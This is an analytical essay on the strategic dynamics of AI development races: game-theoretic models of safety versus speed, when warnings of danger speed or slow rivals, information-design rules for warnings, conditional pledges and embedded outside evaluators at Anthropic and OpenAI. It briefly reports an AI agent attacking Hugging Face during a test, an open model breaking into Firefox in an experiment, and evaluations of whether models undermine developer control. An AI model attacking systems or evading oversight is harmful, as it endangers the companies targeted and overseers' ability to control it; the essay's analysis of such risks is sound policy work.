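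A laggard's recklessness matters more if the laggard can cause a disaster without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by letting the loser's safety level count for up to half of overall safety. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 1 and the laggard chooses 0.1. If only the winner's choice counts and the leader is sure to win, the risk of disaster is zero. If both choices count equally, the risk is 45 percent, even before either side changes its behaviour.

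States would also change how much safety they choose if the loser's choices affected the risk, because safety work would slow a state as much as before but bring it only part of the benefit. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, states that would have chosen full safety choose 55 percent when the loser's choices count as much as the winner's. In simulations of all three information cases, the risk rises as the loser's choices account for more of it.

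AI developers are in this more dangerous version of the race, at least for smaller disasters. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and did not require OpenAI to win the race first. Models that trail the leaders can also do damage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, attack the Firefox browser in a controlled experiment. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that such models are only six or seven months behind the leaders on cybersecurity.

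### How close are the leaders?

The leading AI developers are very close, as far as outsiders can tell. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By the time of Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top.

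The ranking also depends on who is measuring. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it in robotics (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

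Leads do not last long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder reported that after GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times in less than two and a half years, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4, so some of the 17 were a company replacing its own model.

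The gap between countries is wider and more stable. According to Epoch AI, the United States has led China by an average of about seven months since 2023, and the lead has never fallen below four months.

All of these rankings cover models that outsiders can test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Two companies that look level in the rankings may therefore have unreleased models that differ widely in capability.

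### How decisive is the AI race?

How close rivals are is a separate question from how much a small lead would matter. The lead in released models changes hands often, which suggests that a small lead there currently settles very little. A developer that skipped two weeks of safety testing to get ahead could expect to be overtaken before long.

But these are leads in product releases, whereas the prize in the model goes to whoever finishes first. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few weeks might grow rather than disappear. In his September essay, Amodei gave AI's role in its own development as a reason to slow down, but a rival who shares his view of the technology may conclude that the last stretch of the race will be decisive.

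Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, though the war could also explain most of these changes.

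Nobody has measured m for AI, and a benchmark can't provide it, because the model expresses capability in units of the speed a developer gives up to be fully safe. As a rough guide, at m = 6, a developer that abandoned safety altogether would beat an equally capable rival that insisted on full safety 99.8 percent of the time. Odds that lopsided are plausible because full safety in the model means no risk of disaster at all. Nobody knows how to guarantee that for a system much more capable than people, so a developer that insisted on it might have to wait for years, and a reckless rival would almost certainly win.

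So the race could already be above the crossover point, despite all the changes of leader. It is more likely to be above that point in a final stretch in which AI automates AI research. Developers' beliefs matter as much as the facts, since a company that expects a small lead to be decisive will cut corners even if it is wrong. In an article first published online in 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about imminent transformative AI could add to the risk in this way. They also cited experts who thought such progress was decades away, a reassurance that is less convincing now.

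### What this means for benchmarks and internal results

Benchmark scores for released models probably do little harm of this kind. Any large developer can pay for access to a rival's model and run its own tests, so Anthropic and OpenAI would know how close they are even without a public ranking. Rankings may still add some pressure by making the closeness common knowledge, including among investors and politicians.

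Publishing internal results is different because rivals don't already have them. Suppose two laboratories that look level in public each have a much stronger model in training. If disclosure showed that one was far ahead, the leader would have room for more safety work, but the news might also destroy an agreement to share the benefits. If it showed that they were level, both would have reason to cut corners on safety. Nobody can know the result beforehand, but the similar public scores make a close one quite likely. Under these theoretical models, publishing detailed internal scores would therefore be most dangerous late in a decisive race between bitter rivals.

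Secrecy can also do harm, because a developer can race against a lead that does not exist. Albert Einstein later wrote that if he had known Germany would fail to develop an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain, because each firm must be able to see a breach in time to respond.

Both capability models leave out that benefit of openness, because each side chooses its safety level once and cannot make it depend on what the other does. The models are a reason for caution about publishing how *good* a laboratory's secret AI model is, but a much weaker reason for hiding whether the laboratory has kept to an agreed speed limit, which an inspector could often confirm without publishing a capability score.

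## When does public evidence of danger speed up a race?

Good news about safety can end restraint, and news that rivals are evenly matched can make them reckless. Bad news about safety could also do harm, by speeding up a race under some conditions. It seems harmless to publish because high danger makes joint pacing an equilibrium in the two-developer example, but in some other models greater danger does not slow a race.

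### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which appeared in December 2025, models two players who can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the first mover wins a prize V, while the other player gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

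first mover: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: −(1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares moving first with moving second. Moving first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. The paper calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because letting its rival deploy would be worse.

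Suppose π is 0.8 and I is 10.

| Cost of catastrophe, D | A player moves first if the prize exceeds | Deployment is worth its risk if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

If D is 100 and the prize is 30, the first mover expects to lose 6 and the second mover expects to lose 20, so each wants to move first.

Greater danger therefore widens the range in which players race at a loss, but it does not make them move sooner, because the middle column never changes. The result also concerns how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely it is. If new evidence lowered π from 0.8 to 0.5, the prize would have to exceed 20 before anyone wanted to move first. So even in this model, evidence that a catastrophe is more likely than people thought should delay deployment a little.

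Danger speeds up the race in a variant of the model where each player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Each player then sees extra risk in letting its rival go first, which gives it another reason to move first itself. Suppose a player believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. It moves first if the prize exceeds 6.25 when D is 100, and at any prize when D is 200. The paper calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and predicts that a warning shot would make such players hurry. Both rivals may believe their own system is safer, but at most one can be right. Good public evidence about whose system was safer would give the player with the less safe system a reason to wait.

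### Does holding back make anyone safer?

The cancellation argument compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. It leaves out the possibility that both hold back, which in the example would spare each an expected loss. The paper's reason for leaving this out is that the race has already begun, so a player should take its rival's acceleration for granted. In RAND's model, by contrast, both countries can choose between speeds, and joint pacing is an equilibrium if the shared harm is large enough.

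The two-developer example shows both results. Suppose news lowers every payoff under high danger by 3, except when both developers pace. Against a racing rival, a developer now gets −2 by racing and −4 by pacing. Racing is still better by 2, because the news lowers both payoffs equally. Against a pacing rival, it gets 0 by racing and 4 by pacing, so pacing is better by 4 instead of 1. Pacing is now the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to pace, down from two thirds. The news leaves the comparison between racing and pacing unchanged only for a developer that is certain its rival will race.

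Even that certainty is not enough if a developer can make itself safer by holding back alone, as the leading firm can in Fudenberg and Koh's safety-threshold model. The leader's choice changes the danger, so the danger doesn't cancel out, and a high enough hazard gives the leader reason to slow down for a while even if its rival always races.

A third model lies between these two. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several laboratories whose research adds to a common danger. A laboratory can reduce the danger by slowing down, but it bears only part of the harm its speed adds. Gan studies the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories cross this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises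 their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower speed, its rivals also slow down, but not to that speed, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

These figures are hypothetical. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example, then set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The model shows that firms could rationally race at such a high risk, but not that real firms would do so.

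AI developers are probably closest to this middle case. A developer that slows down is less likely to cause an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face, but slowing down doesn't protect it from a rival's accidents. The cancellation argument is stronger if the worst danger comes from whichever system is finished first and each developer is sure that somebody will finish one.

### When danger is evidence of power

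An AI agent that can break into a well-defended company is dangerous, but also useful to anyone who wants to break into companies. News of such an agent can therefore make rivals both more afraid of AI and more eager to have it.

In the high-danger table, a developer that races alone gets 3, while two that both pace get 4 each. If the news raises the lone racer's payoff by more than 1, racing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Even an increase of 0.5 does harm, because a developer must then be 80 percent sure that its rival will pace, up from 67 percent, before pacing is its best choice.

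News of danger usually also lowers the value of racing, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Consider a leader who thinks that doom is 15 percent likely, and nine times as bad as victory is good. By the formula given earlier for a lone builder of superintelligence, this leader prefers joint restraint, because the probability of doom is above the threshold of 10 percent. Then a report convinces the leader that doom is 20 percent likely, but that the prize is three times as large as it seemed. The threshold rises to 25 percent, so the leader would now rather build alone, despite being more frightened than before. Somebody who already believed that AI would be enormously powerful would learn less about the prize from the same report, and might respond only to the danger.

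According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus for investors set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and in the same document the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Some Chinese reactions to Anthropic's Mythos model fit the pattern. Anthropic declined to sell Mythos openly because of the danger, and gave access to about 200 selected organisations. In June, Huxiu's commentary *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026) noted that Mythos produced 181 working attacks on a test where the previous model had produced 2. It concluded that China must keep control of its own AI, and dismissed Anthropic's appeal for a joint pause as fear marketing ahead of a share sale. In August, Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that China privately feared this closed American model, which it could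 not use.

The commentary is one writer's opinion, and neither source shows that anyone in China spent more or moved faster because of Mythos. China had been building its own models for years, and American restrictions on chips had already given it a reason to want independence.

American officials have also used AI's power as a reason to press on. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July, the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. On 13 September 2026, soon after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters asked Donald Trump whether the industry could slow down. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026).

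This is poor evidence that the warnings sped anything up. His government had already been trying to win the race for more than a year and a half. He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" that he didn't identify, as PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported, and said the feared scenarios would not happen. Since he didn't believe in the danger, it was not his reason for racing, and at most the warnings failed to slow him down.

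*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the broader historical claim that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning of the danger. AI's rapid improvement would explain that timing equally well and more simply, since it would have alarmed experts and attracted investment even if no investor had listened to the warnings.

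### An alarm that makes each side expect a race

An alarm could start a race without changing anyone's payoffs, because joint racing remains an equilibrium under high danger. Suppose both developers know that danger is high and each is 75 percent sure that the other will pace, so both pace. Then a dramatic incident fills the news, and commentators on each side predict that the other side will rush to secure the technology. If each developer's confidence falls to 60 percent, both race, although neither has learned anything new about AI. This is at least possible, since the experiment with random public signals showed that people can coordinate on a signal that carries no information.

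What leaders say just after an alarm could decide whether expectations shift toward racing or pacing, and a threat to race may be easier to believe than a promise to pace. Aumann's objection to promises was that every developer gains if its rival paces, so even a developer that means to race will promise restraint. By the same reasoning, no developer gains by frightening its rival into racing, so a rival that hears "we are going to race" has good reason to believe it, unless the speaker was trying to impress voters, investors or some other audience. Trump was answering American reporters, but Chinese leaders could hear him too. *Against racing to AGI* gives this kind of provocation as one reason racing may not serve even the racer's own interests.

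Reactions in China to the September warnings were mixed. In the state-run Global Times, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that anxiety about China was distorting American policy and that no winner could escape AI's risks. A country that is behind would want its rival to believe this whether or not it was true. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on the same day that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers the American researchers described. That report would have given an American official slightly more reason to expect restraint from China. In London, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urged people to take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as an excuse to escalate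 the rivalry with Beijing.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a rival's unsafe move made players more likely to choose unsafe development themselves, which gives some support to the idea that expectations can tip a race. Players who started unsafely also tended to continue unsafely. To interpret these results, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When spreading depended strongly on payoffs, the winning strategy was to start unsafely and then copy the rival if risk was capped at 60 percent, but to start safely before copying the rival if the cap was 90 percent. However, a much noisier version of the simulation fitted the real players better. The experiment also did not test the effect of an alarm, because every player knew the risk from the start.

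Nobody has documented a public alarm that caused rival AI developers to stop pacing together and start racing. The incidents of 2026 could not have caused that switch, because the leading developers were already racing when the news broke.

### Safety advances that invite more speed

Evidence of danger often comes with a remedy. When OpenAI analysed the Hugging Face attack, it also reported that changing a model's instructions and software could make such break-ins far rarer. News that a danger is real but manageable can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver may go faster because the car has better brakes.

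*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between two states to deploy a technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that learns enough can deploy without risking a disaster.

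*Safety Not Guaranteed* works through an example in which one state starts a step ahead and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Under the model's rules, the race ends in disaster with the following probabilities. Where there is more than one equilibrium, the figure is for the safest one.

| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | Overall risk if losing is 30% as bad as a disaster | Overall risk if losing is 60% as bad |
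|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

When losing the race is only 30 percent as bad as a disaster and the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of one, both states wait, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 22 to 16 percent leads both to deploy their most powerful versions immediately, which raises the overall risk from 4 to 17 percent. Even if further advances made the most powerful version as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would be slightly higher than the original 4 percent, because the states would no longer wait.

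Between more hostile states, the same advance lowers the overall risk from 24 percent to 17. These states were already deploying their most powerful versions at 22 percent, so the advance could not make them less restrained. Risk compensation therefore matters most between rivals who are holding back. It is a small worry for AI in late 2026, when the race is already reckless, but it will be a larger one if the leading developers begin to pace themselves.

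Safety progress is more helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it raises the level of capability that carries no risk. Firms then give up less growth by staying at that level, so pacing becomes easier to sustain. The two models differ in what safety research produces. Research that makes a reckless deployment somewhat less likely to go wrong can tempt people into it, while research that makes a higher level of capability fully safe gives them a better alternative. Much current safety work, such as monitoring agents for signs of trouble, looks more like the first kind.

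Neither model has been tested against historical evidence. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that partial improvements in safety might persuade governments to use them too soon, but their paper gives no case in which this has happened.

### Warnings that bring in new racers

A warning can also persuade people outside the race to join it. More competitors make restraint more difficult, because each developer must trust more rivals to hold back. In Gan's model, adding laboratories also makes each one race harder, if the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories.

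The clearest historical case is the atomic bomb. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the large American programme came more than two years later, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. There is strong evidence that fear of Germany mattered, since the scientists gave it as their reason at the time and Einstein later said he would have done nothing without it.

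However, a public report on AI safety might create a different kind of fear. Einstein's letter was private and concerned a weapon in an enemy's hands. The danger both sides shared was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Edward Teller worried, and there is no sign that this made anyone hurry. Einstein's warning helped to start the American project, but fear of a German bomb cannot explain all of it. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on grounds of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States carried out its first test two months after Germany surrendered.

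Warnings about AI may have helped create some of the laboratories now in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives three examples that fit the saviour premium, in which leaders justified racing by their own concern for safety. Amodei argued that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to influence the industry's standards, Elon Musk founded xAI to counter rivals he considered misaligned, and Sam Altman presented American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian states.

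Altman described the link more directly in 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent people to warn of the danger, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. This is good evidence that warnings influenced who entered the race, though founders have a motive to say they started a business to prevent harm.

It is much less certain that the warnings made AI arrive sooner. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to speed up its own products, so the extra competitor probably did speed up development. But Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone. Without OpenAI, another company might have released something similar a year or two later.

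Altman's reasoning in 2015 also shows that a warning of danger can draw someone into the race only if it doesn't persuade them that others will hold back. He wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He believed in the danger but thought there was almost no chance that others would hold back. In the two-developer example, a developer with those beliefs also races under high danger, and more evidence of danger would not change its decision unless that evidence also gave it some reason to expect its rivals to hold back.

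## How can evidence of danger be released so that it supports restraint?

People who hold evidence of danger can release all or part of it, to everyone or only to some rival developers, now or later, and with or without a promise about what they will do themselves. Each choice affects whether a developer that learns of the danger also has reason to expect its rivals to hold back.

### A rule for issuing warnings

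Information design is the branch of economics that studies how much to reveal. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out its basic method in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate but must report whatever the investigation finds. Suppose 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, an incriminated defendant is exactly 50 percent likely to be guilty. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor investigates.

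The same method works on two developers who each put the probability of high danger at 0.5. We assume for now that they pace whenever pacing is an equilibrium. As before, they average 1.5 with no further evidence, and 3 if an institute tests for danger and always publishes the true result.

Now suppose the institute commits to a different rule, which the developers know. If danger is high, it always issues a warning. If danger is low, it tosses a coin to decide whether to issue the same warning or announce that danger is low. It will issue a warning 75 percent of the time, and two thirds of its warnings will be true. After a warning, each developer therefore puts the probability of high danger at 2/3, which is just enough for both to pace. They get 4 each when there is a warning and 2 each when there isn't, for an average of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

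No public rule can do better. Whatever the institute announces, the developers' updated probabilities must average to their starting probability, p. When p is below 2/3, the best the institute can do is move the probability to either 0, where each developer gets 2, or 2/3, where each gets 4. This gives each developer an average of 2 + 3p, compared with 2 + 2p under full disclosure. When p is above 2/3, the developers are already pacing, and the best rule is to publish nothing.

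### Why the rule is a bad idea

The extra half point comes from false alarms, each of which reduces the developers' margin for doubt. The table shows what happens as the institute issues more false alarms.

| Share of low-danger cases with a warning | Chance of high danger after a warning | Confidence needed in the rival | Average payoff at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 67% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 80% | 83% | 3.25 |
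| 50% | 67% | 100% | 3.5 |
| 75% | 57% | no level is enough | 1.5 |

The 50 percent rule works only if each developer is certain that the other will pace. If each were only 80 percent sure, they would pace after an honest report of high danger but race after a warning issued under this rule. If they expected each other to race whatever the institute announced, they would average 1.5 under every rule in the table.

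The institute also has to know what the developers believe. If they initially put the probability of high danger at 45 percent instead of 50, a warning raises it only to 62 percent, and both race. Ui finds a similar trade-off in a model of firms choosing how much to produce. A publisher that knows how much private evidence costs the firms may do best to publish nothing, but one that doesn't know can always improve its worst case by publishing more precise information.

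The institute also has a reason to break the rule. When danger is low and the coin toss rules out a warning, warning the developers anyway would get them 4 each instead of 2. But if they suspect that the institute always warns, they learn nothing from its warnings and go back to racing.

Developers can also investigate for themselves. After a warning, a developer that secretly ran a perfect test could race whenever the alarm was false, and would expect a payoff of 4.67 instead of 4. If both developers did this, the false alarms would stop working and the average payoff would drop to 3. The institute would have gained nothing, and people who heard about the false alarms might ignore the next true alarm.

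Developers who understood the rule might even vote for it, so it need not deceive them. But governments, employees and the public would hear the same warnings, and a third of the time they would be preparing for a danger the institute knew was low. The institute would be choosing its words for their effect on people instead of giving them the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues for the opposite approach. Cotra thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

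### Agreeing before the evidence arrives

Developers can do better than 3.5 without any false alarms if they can first sign a binding contract that fines either of them more than 2 for racing. Both then pace at any level of danger and get 4 each.

In the two-developer example, the developers could sign the same contract after the test, since both prefer joint pacing to joint racing in either table. But real evidence of danger often also shows who is ahead, and a developer that learns it is winning may want better terms or no deal, especially if the agreement also shares the benefits.

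A milder contract would require pacing only if an agreed test found high danger. It would give the developers an average of 3, the same as full disclosure at its best, but they would no longer have to rely on each other's goodwill after a finding of high danger.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Such a contract requires developers to agree beforehand on a trigger, which is a finding that would oblige them to slow down. A trigger is most useful when rivals can see whether a developer has reached it. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He may well mean it, but rivals cannot observe what a company believes.

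Even a written threshold can leave room for argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research. If the company and an evaluator with extensive access to its private data can disagree about this, a rival without that access has little chance of telling whether the threshold has been crossed.

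It therefore matters who decides whether danger is high. Suppose two developers start at 0.5 and promise to pace once danger is high, but each has to recognise the danger for itself and has only a 60 percent chance of doing so. As in the earlier example with those odds, both race and average 1.5.

Now suppose a single outside judge rules for both developers, announces each ruling to both at once, and never raises a false alarm. Like each developer, the judge recognises high danger only 60 percent of the time. When the judge does recognise it, neither developer has to guess at the other's conclusion. Each knows that the other has heard the same ruling, so both can pace. They average 0.5 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) + 0.5 × 2 = 2.4.

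### Pledges that wait for others to join

A developer that promises unconditionally to pace may end up pacing alone, with a payoff of −1. It can avoid this risk with a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if enough rivals also sign. When danger is high and the pledge is binding once in effect, a developer that signs gets 4 if its rival signs and 1 if it doesn't. A developer that refuses gets 1 either way, so signing cannot leave it worse off.

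A conditional pledge helps most when there are many rivals. In the earlier example, five developers could not pace because none could be confident enough in all four of the others. Each can sign a conditional pledge without that confidence, because if anyone refuses, the pledge never takes effect and nobody has lost anything by offering.

Deciding how many signatures are enough is the hard part. Governments face the same choice when they write treaties. The Paris Agreement on climate change could take effect once 55 parties responsible for 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined, and it did so within a year of its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 must be ratified by all 44 countries on a named list, and it has never taken effect because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

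If a single racer can cancel everyone else's restraint, a pacing pledge needs to include everyone who could win. Mark Zuckerberg's opposition would then be enough to block it. Developers could leave out a company that was far behind and agree that the pledge lapses if an outsider gets within, say, three months of the leaders. They would still need a way to detect and punish breaches, and antitrust law may limit what American companies can promise each other.

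### Who hears the evidence, and whether they hear it together

| How the evidence gets out | Who can have common knowledge of it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | All developers, if each can count on the others to read it | It may reveal capability or attract new racers |
| One confidential briefing for all rivals | Everyone in the room | Outsiders cannot check the evidence |
| Separate confidential briefings | Nobody, because the knowledge is only mutual | Each developer wonders whether the others have heard |
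| Live talks between two firms or states | The two of them | Other rivals remain in doubt |
| Release to some rivals | At most, the ones who receive it | The rest have no new reason to pace |

Separate briefings can be almost as good as a joint one if the developers know the schedule. An evaluator could tell five developers that each will receive the same report at noon on Friday, then confirm to all of them that everyone has opened it. The children with the private envelopes failed because their father told them the envelopes were coming but not when.

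Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann showed in 2008 that, in the beauty contest model of public information, a publisher should make its information as precise as possible but sometimes withhold it from some people, to keep the audience as a whole from relying on it too heavily. Withholding evidence from one of the two developers would not help them. If danger is high and only one of them learns it, the other still puts the danger at 0.5 and races, so the informed one races too.

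Confidential channels suit evidence that would also teach rivals how to build stronger systems. The planned US-China incident channel could serve this purpose between governments. Cotra doubts that private sharing would work between companies. She writes that laboratories have tried it and that it is very difficult, because companies find it hard, socially and legally, to give competitors detailed information. Companies therefore learn about each other's safety work mainly from published papers and risk reports, though she finds that these seldom contain enough detail for another company to copy a method.

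### Outside assessors at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator offers a way around this problem. The company shows its secrets to outsiders whom rivals might trust, and the outsiders publish their conclusions. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

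Since October, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They may publish what they find, and Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was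 allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. The company would not give the committee the full report either, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

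Anthropic's reason is serious, since details of how a laboratory doubled its speed could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions mean that those rivals have to take the conclusion on trust. The evaluator can partly remedy this by judging the redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the company's reasons for each kind of redaction.

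Not everyone would trust METR's judgement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. That is true, but a company that suddenly dismissed its evaluators would alarm its rivals more than most reports could.

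### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. These organisations can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports. OpenAI may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable |
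| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

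Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may use what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

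Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's conditions. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and take no payment. They will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI turned down. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, including those on internal models. The committee could act on these complete findings, which rivals will not see.

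Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise.

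### What a rival can infer from silence

If no alarming findings about a company's models come out, its rivals will want to know whether there was any danger to find. Suppose a rival puts the chance of high danger at 50 percent, and an evaluator would find proof of it 90 percent of the time if it existed. If the evaluator is free to publish, silence lowers the rival's estimate to 9 percent. If the company could suppress half of such findings, silence lowers it only to 35 percent. If the company could suppress them all, the estimate stays at 50 percent. OpenAI will be able to suppress any such finding Transluce makes about its internal models, so Transluce's silence about them will not change a rival's estimate.

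Silence about whether a company has kept a promise can lead people to suspect that it hasn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Anyone with good news that others can check has a reason to reveal it, so those who stay silent probably have bad news.

The inference is weaker when silence can have an innocent explanation, but it can still do damage. Suppose danger is high, and a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is keeping to an agreed limit, which is enough for the developer to pace. The rival then admits an evaluator who could confirm that it has kept to the limit. But half of all companies that had kept to the limit would block the statement to protect commercial secrets. If no statement appears, the chance that the rival has kept to the limit falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3), or 54 percent. The developer then races against a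 rival that may have kept to the limit, whereas it would have paced if the rival had not admitted an evaluator.

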